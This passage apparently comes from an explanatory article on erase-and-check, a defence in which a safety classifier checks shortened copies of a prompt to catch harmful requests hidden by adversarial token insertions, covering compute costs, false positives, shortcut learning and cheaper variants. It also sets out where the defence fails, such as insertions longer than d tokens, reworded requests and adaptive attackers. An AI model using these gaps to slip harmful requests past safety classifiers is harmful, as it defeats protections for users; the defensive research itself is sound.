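The number of copies depends on where the attacker may insert text. For an input of 50 tokens and d = 6, the gate has to run 7 times if the attacker can add text only at the end, or only at the beginning. It has to run 286 times if the attacker can insert one block anywhere, and about 18 million times if the attacker can scatter the six tokens. On a single A100 GPU, DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds with two, 4.6 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six.

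False positives also accumulate over repeated checks, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. If the gate wrongly flagged each copy of a safe prompt with a probability of 0.05%, independently, 286 checks would block 13% of safe prompts. Real errors overlap, so the rate is lower. In a test on 120 safe prompts that ChatGPT had written for the study, DistilBERT wrongly blocked two, or about 1.7%, when it checked for one block of up to 30 tokens. That is still over 30 times the false-positive rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached in production.

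Safe twins would be a harder test. "Explain how to open my own locked car without anyone noticing" is safe because of the words "my own". Without them, the prompt looks like a request for help with theft, so a gate that has learned the distinction well may flag the shortened copy. Kumar and colleagues reduced false positives by including shortened safe prompts in training with the label "safe". Doing this with twins like this one would teach the gate to pass requests it should probably block.

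#### Why the gate's own accuracy still matters

Erase-and-check guarantees detection only for harmful prompts that the gate catches in their original form. All the harmful prompts in the DistilBERT experiment came from AdvBench and all the safe ones from ChatGPT, so a classifier could score 100% by recognizing the source. Such a classifier might miss many harmful prompts of another kind. Training it not to rely on shortcuts can raise the detection rate on new kinds of harmful prompts, and erase-and-check extends that rate to the same prompts with short insertions by an attacker.

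In a gate that reads responses, the procedure would also work against short refusal phrases at the start of harmful responses. If WildGuard flags a harmful response without the phrase "I cannot fulfill your request", it will also flag the shortened copy that lacks the phrase. With d = 20 and erasure only from the beginning, this would take up to 21 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model for each response.

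Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less compute but offer no guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened copies caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. Another version repeatedly erases the token whose removal raises the harm score most. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of attacked prompts and wrongly blocked fewer than 4% of safe ones. But the attacks in these tests targeted the plain DistilBERT gate, not the defences built around it, so the results don't show how well those defences withstand an adaptive attacker.

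Even the full procedure's guarantee covers only added text of at most d tokens. If an attacker adds more tokens or rewords the harmful request itself, the shortened copies may not include a prompt that the gate is known to catch.
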